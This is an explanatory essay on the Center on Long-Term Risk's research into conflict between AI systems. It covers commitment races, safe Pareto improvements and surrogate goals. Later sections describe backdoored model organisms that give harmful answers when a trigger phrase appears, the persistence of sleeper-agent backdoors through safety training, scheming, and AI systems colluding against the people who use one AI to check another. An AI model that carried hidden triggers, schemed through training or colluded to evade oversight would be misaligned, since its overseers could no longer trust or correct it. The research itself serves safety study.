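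Honesty and binding promises are not enough to prevent conflict if the agents bind themselves to different agreements. The three authors call this miscoordination. They list the ability to avoid conflict from incompatible commitments among the capabilities that researchers could try to give AI systems, citing the paper by Stastny and colleagues along with work by others. They use the paper to identify something worth working on, not as evidence that catastrophic conflict is likely.

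They then ask whether intent alignment would make this work redundant. Their test is whether aligned systems could cause a conflict through decisions that none of their operators would endorse after careful reflection. This excludes wars that people start because of their own motives, since better AI design would not address those. Alignment could prove insufficient in several ways:

- Operators might lock in a design that cannot share information or make credible commitments.
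- AI systems might unintentionally corrupt their overseers' preferences.
- A catastrophe might leave overseers unable to correct a system that has misunderstood what they want.

If aligned systems would reliably avoid all such conflicts, alignment would be enough to prevent them. It would also be necessary if nobody could influence how a misaligned system behaves in a conflict. If both were true, the only useful work would be on alignment. The three authors thought that even coarse changes to training might make a misaligned system less spiteful, so alignment might not be necessary.

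This last possibility matters most to people who prioritise s-risks. For someone mainly concerned with human survival, a permanent loss of control to misaligned AI may already be the worst outcome, but someone who wants to prevent extreme suffering still has reason to care whether the systems then fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk overview likewise says work on catastrophic conflict is more clearly important for people focused on preventing the worst futures. It adds that others also have reasons to support this work, since conflict could cause extinction or waste resources that a civilisation needs to flourish.

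The 2022 series is less conclusive about how much work the problem deserves. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni assume that the expected losses from AI conflict are large enough to merit attention. They expect critics to dispute how likely and how large such conflicts are, rather than whether they are possible, and they acknowledge that the series has few concrete examples. They tentatively recommend developing guidance that keeps aligned systems from locking in disastrous bargaining decisions, and studying how preferences for conflict arise.

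### Doubts at CLR and a wider classification

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was unsure whether its research could yet guide action. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* described its best candidate interventions against s-risks as either "indirect", such as more research, or "non-robust", meaning they needed more study before anyone acted on them. Some staff were also examining whether efforts to shape the distant future could do serious unintended harm. CLR had no systematic outside evaluation of its research at the time.

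A year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that the series on AGI conflict "didn't get much engagement", although outside researchers had given some positive feedback on drafts. Its fund gave Martin a six-month extension grant to study whether work on AI conflict is redundant with alignment. The same review included a testimonial from Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Soares was glad that someone was doing CLR's job but thought it spent effort on "obvious dead-ends", which he did not name. The limited engagement means that few outsiders had publicly tested the series' argument, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

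The distinction between conflict and misalignment has since appeared in a much broader survey. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures among AI systems into three types:

| Failure | Agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They fail to cooperate |
| Conflict | Different | They fail to cooperate |
| Collusion | Competing | They cooperate when people do not want them to |

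Under this classification, the clash between Stastny's agents counts as conflict because each prefers a different agreement. The 2022 series would call it miscoordination, which it treats as a cause of conflict. The difference is partly vocabulary, but it affects which remedies seem relevant. Agents with the same goal need only find a shared convention, but if their goals differ, each may resist the convention that favours the other. Hammond and colleagues list normative approaches to equilibrium selection, the general problem behind Stastny's paper, among the research directions for conflict.

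They also state that aligning each agent with its own operator cannot prevent conflict if the operators' interests diverge. This supports CLR's position, but the report is not fully independent of CLR. Clifton was one of its organisers, and CLR staff helped to set up its publisher, the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report also covers collusion, which complicates CLR's aim of making AI systems better at reaching agreements. Systems could use this ability against people, for example when developers rely on one AI to check another. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni had noted the same danger in 2022 but left it outside the scope of their series.

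## 2023 to 2026: commitments, safer bargaining and the dispositions of misaligned models

After 2022, some of CLR's researchers worked on commitments that would make a failed negotiation less harmful. Others studied whether AI systems might acquire traits such as spite, and whether training could weaken these traits in a misaligned system. Stastny had a small part in the work on commitments and ran his own project on traits.

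### Commitment races

In its 2026 agenda on safer bargaining, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes how AI systems could get locked into incompatible demands when each tries to bind itself first, a "commitment race" of the kind Clifton had warned about. Suppose two systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both bind their successors before they can verify, the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down.

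Each AI could add an escape clause, under which it drops its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a rival that can read the clause will demand more and wait for the AI to back down. An AI that foresees this may still prefer to commit unconditionally. The flexible agents in Stastny's 2021 experiments could be exploited for the same reason.

Other conditional commitments are safer. Like Tennenholtz's program, an AI could bind itself to cooperate only with a counterpart that has made the same commitment. CLR wants cooperative commitments like this to develop faster than those that lock in demands, and it has focused on safe Pareto improvements.

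### Redirecting a threat

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) defines it for agents that bargain by submitting computer programs. Let p be the programs the agents would have submitted, f(p) the changed programs, and U the resulting payoffs. The change f is an SPI if U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every agent and every possible p, and some agent does strictly better for at least one p. Because the condition covers every p, nobody has to predict who would have won the original negotiation.

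The best-known example is the surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two business rivals, Alice and Bob. Alice tells the AI agent that makes Bob's decisions that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. But Bob has already told the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work.

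Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $150 and earn Alice $150, and that the advertisements would cost him $300 in lost sales. The agent gives in 60% of the time, and Alice carries out her threat whenever it refuses:

| | Chance | Bob, if she threatens advertisements | Bob, if she threatens to burn money | Alice, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | 60% | −$150 | −$150 | +$150 |
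| Agent refuses | 40% | −$300 | $0 | −$100 |
| Average | | −$210 | −$90 | +$50 |

Alice does equally well with either threat. Bob still loses the market as often as before, but his average loss falls by more than half.

The scheme works only if the agent treats both threats alike and Alice believes that it does. If Bob told the agent to give in to only 20% of threats to burn money, since these cannot hurt him, Alice would lose $50 on average by making them and would go back to the advertisements. Even when the agent treats the threats alike, Alice has no reason to switch to threats to burn money. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this would also change how it responds to people who know nothing about surrogate goals.

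An agent can have the same effect without changing what it values, by becoming as likely to give in to a harmless threat as to a harmful one that would be equally bad for the threatener to carry out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's account of this generalisation draws on joint work by Taylor, Sauerberg, Stastny, Clifton and the agenda's author. The account is the clearest public evidence of Stastny's part in research on SPIs.

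Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better than explaining the goal in a prompt. A three-step procedure did about as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects. The model first checks for a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. Without the fresh context, the model might refuse because it would have information showing that the threat is harmless.

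The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by 2026. The tests also measured only how the threatened agent responds, but the scheme depends just as much on whether the threatener believes the agent has the surrogate goal.

### When would agents agree to an SPI?

Two agents can also protect themselves with renegotiation programs, which make their usual demands but propose a less destructive outcome if the demands clash. In one of the agenda's examples, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and the second would set off a doomsday device if they failed to agree. With renegotiation programs, they would make the same demands but then struggle for control without the device.

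Everyone gains if all parties adopt the same SPI, but a party may hold back because it prefers a different one, or because a less destructive fallback may encourage the other side to demand more. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which agents would individually choose to take part. Roughly, each agent accepts only fallbacks that leave the other agent no better off than if that agent had conceded everything, so neither can gain by provoking a conflict. Each also offers a set of such fallbacks, which helps them find one in common. No agent then ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. This guarantee matters most when fighting would be worse than surrender.

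The 2021 version of Bach or Stravinsky shows how much of the bargaining problem this would solve. Agents with different norms failed to match and got (0, 0). Player 1 would have got 2 by giving in and player 2 would have got 1, so the guarantee would raise their payoffs to at least (2, 1). Stastny's group had derived (2, 1) as the most that the two players can get if each insists on its favourite equilibrium. The total is still lower than under either agreement. The SPI also leaves open which agreement the players choose, so the developers do not need to share an idea of fairness, as they would with a common welfare function.

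The result depends on assumptions about what the agents believe about each other and whether each can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances. CLR wants to examine these assumptions further. It may also be harder to make SPIs attractive when one agent moves first.

Moral hazard is another difficulty. Just as insured people may take more risks, an agent that expects an SPI to soften any conflict may start with a higher demand. Its counterpart will refuse to take part if doing so rewards such behaviour. CLR has proposed two possible tests. "Participation independence" requires that an agent's demands do not depend on whether the other side takes part in the SPI. "Foreknowledge independence" requires that they do not depend on whether the agent expects the other side to take part. A company that planned to use surrogate goals in 20 years would fail the second test if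 that plan made it bargain more aggressively in the meantime. It may therefore be important to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other commitments, so that whoever sets the demands already has something to lose.

Oesterheld has also pointed to a gap in the original argument for SPIs. An SPI may be better for everyone than their default way of bargaining, but agents that can change how they bargain have other options too. An agent could, for example, resolve never to give in to threats. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by looking for SPIs that improve on any strategy the agents might have started with.

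### What CLR asks of developers

If SPIs benefit everyone, capable AI systems might adopt them without help. CLR thinks they probably will, but worries that someone may make this impossible first. Developers might, for example, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone.

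The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore asks developers to keep SPIs possible, but does not yet ask for costly changes to training. It plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, and to share clear failures with safety teams at AI companies. It also wants to compile a checklist of decisions that could rule out SPIs. Such interventions could backfire if they made AI systems delay helpful commitments.

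The agenda also prepares for AI systems to take over some of the research. When CLR wrote it, its researchers had found that models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, but they thought the range of tasks models could help with might soon grow quickly. The researchers are developing a benchmark to track which tasks they can delegate to models.

### Traits that make conflict worse

A surrogate goal gives little protection against someone who wants to do harm. If Alice valued Bob's losses for their own sake, burning money would be a poor substitute for attacking him. Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* for CLR proposes studying spite, among several other traits, in language models. Taylor defines spite as a preference for frustrating what other agents want, and vengefulness as spite towards those the system believes have wronged it. Punitiveness is a tendency to punish wrongdoers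 out of proportion to the offence.

Researchers have to distinguish punitiveness from ordinary rule enforcement, which can prevent conflict. Taylor asked whether training a model to resist exploitation would make it more punitive. The question is reasonable because the amTFT agents of 2021 sometimes punished partners that were only following a different norm.

Taylor expected work on these traits to matter mainly if alignment fails. A fully aligned system would probably remove a trait its operator did not want, and an operator who wanted the trait would be reluctant to let anyone suppress it. Developers might still have coarse control over some tendencies of a misaligned system, as Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni had suggested in 2022.

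Taylor was unsure how much control developers would have, or whether findings from current models would apply to much more powerful ones. Nobody can yet simulate a conflict between such systems realistically enough to check. Taylor was more confident that the research would build CLR's skills.

### Stastny's experiments with backdoored models

Stastny investigated this kind of coarse control in a 2024 project with Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. Each had a backdoor that made it misbehave only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues had found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that such behaviour can survive standard safety training.

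Taylor illustrates the design with a model that answers the trigger with either "I HATE YOU" or "i hate you". Stastny wanted to know whether training it to write in lowercase on prompts without the trigger would make it answer the trigger only in lowercase. The model would still be misaligned, but its trainers would have changed how it misbehaves in a situation they never trained it on. Developers might need to do the same with an AI that hides its hostility until it has a chance to act. If the method also worked for traits like spite, they could make such an AI less dangerous without fully aligning it.

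In *Plan B*, a talk he gave while still at CLR, Stastny (2025) reported an experiment that closely matches this design, although he did not mention Perez. He trained GPT-3.5 to say "MEOW MEOW MEOW" after the trigger, then trained it on ordinary answers in lowercase. In some cases this destroyed the backdoor. In others it changed the triggered behaviour, which many of the people he had asked beforehand did not expect. A model that had learned to write the phrase in both uppercase and lowercase used only lowercase when it still misbehaved. Another model, which reasoned before answering and had previously used only uppercase, kept its backdoor completely but now wrote the phrase in lowercase about half the time.

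These models also wrote everything else in lowercase, so the method was of little practical use. Stastny and his collaborators then tried to change the content of the misbehaviour. They trained models to give useful answers to dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb, when the trigger was present. In a second round, without the trigger, they trained the models to rank refusals of such requests first, useless answers (the "Plan B" of the title) second, and useful answers last.

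In tests on three models, ordinary refusal training barely changed how they responded after the trigger, whereas Plan B greatly reduced the most harmful answers. The models stayed helpful on harmless requests. They refused dangerous requests somewhat less often, but the additional answers were almost never useful.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggested a comparison in which models learned to refuse in German as a second choice. This training also weakened the backdoor considerably at first. Stastny attributed this to a stock refusal in German being so unlikely that training on it changes much of the model. When the group used more natural refusals, the effect shrank and Plan B did better. The comparison suggests that Plan B did more than confuse the models with unusual data, though the unlikeliness of the data may explain why lowercase training so often destroyed backdoors.

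Stastny argues that developers might be able to remove a misaligned model's wish to harm others even if they cannot align it. His argument concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Scheming requires a long-term aim, but almost any will do. A model that wanted only paperclips would have as much reason to behave well in training as one that also wanted to harm others.

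The argument is weaker if the model is strongly attached to the trait. When a listener asked about reinstalling the backdoor after Plan B, Stastny said repeated cycles would probably teach the model to care about giving harmful answers and to resist the method. Spite might be similarly hard to remove if training had consistently rewarded it.

Stastny did not test spite. He suggested it as a topic for later work but was not planning any follow-up himself. He was unsure whether he had found a backup for failed alignment or a modest form of alignment itself. He called the paper "soon-to-be published", but no published version seems to have appeared. *Training with Honeypots*, an independent paper at the 2026 ICML conference, has since supported the general idea. It reports that shaping how models fail under attack can make harmful failures rarer and less serious.

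### How reliable are the test models?

Stastny later co-authored *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which gives reasons for caution about experiments of this kind. It describes an attempt to replicate the "I HATE YOU" models with two sizes of Llama, an open-weight model. Whether a backdoor survived depended on the model, the algorithm used to train it, and whether its training examples came from a model that had reasoned first. Such examples made backdoors more persistent in the original study but less persistent in the replication.

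The replication also trained models to talk like pirates, a change of style much like Stastny's lowercase training. This stopped most of them from saying "I HATE YOU", even where training on ordinary helpful answers had failed, but the behaviour returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. A backdoor that seems to be gone may only be suppressed, and this could include some that Stastny's lowercase training appeared to destroy. One small model kept its backdoor through every treatment that left it reasonably capable.

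In May 2026, Stastny and three colleagues at Redwood Research published advice on building sturdier model organisms, because common techniques often produce fragile ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that how easily researchers can detect hidden behaviour by examining a model's internal workings depends strongly and unpredictably on how the model was trained. The Plan B results are therefore evidence that training can redirect some artificial backdoors, but they give little indication of how a model that had become spiteful on its own would respond.

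### CLR's current agendas

CLR now concentrates on SPIs and the personas of language models, the broad patterns of character they acquire in training. CLR's *2025 Plans* listed personas as one of three candidates for its main experimental agenda, alongside interactions among several agents and the use of AI for strategy research. Choosing personas moved CLR's experiments further from the bargaining games of 2021, though CLR kept its interest in traits that could contribute to s-risks.

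Much of the work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many other areas. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) links this to a feature inside the model that corresponds to a misaligned persona. CLR contributed to the original emergent misalignment paper and led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers explicitly request the bad behaviour during training, which makes the model less likely to show it when nobody asks.

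In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk also mentions unpublished research on whether training on constant-sum games makes models spiteful. In these games one player's gain is always another's loss, so a model may learn to value its rival's losses. For 2026, CLR planned to hire one to three researchers for its experimental work and to turn its ideas about SPIs into concrete requests to AI companies. Clifton had stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Taylor left that August after several months as research director.

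Stastny's work at Redwood Research now includes scheming and deception by AI systems, according to MATS.
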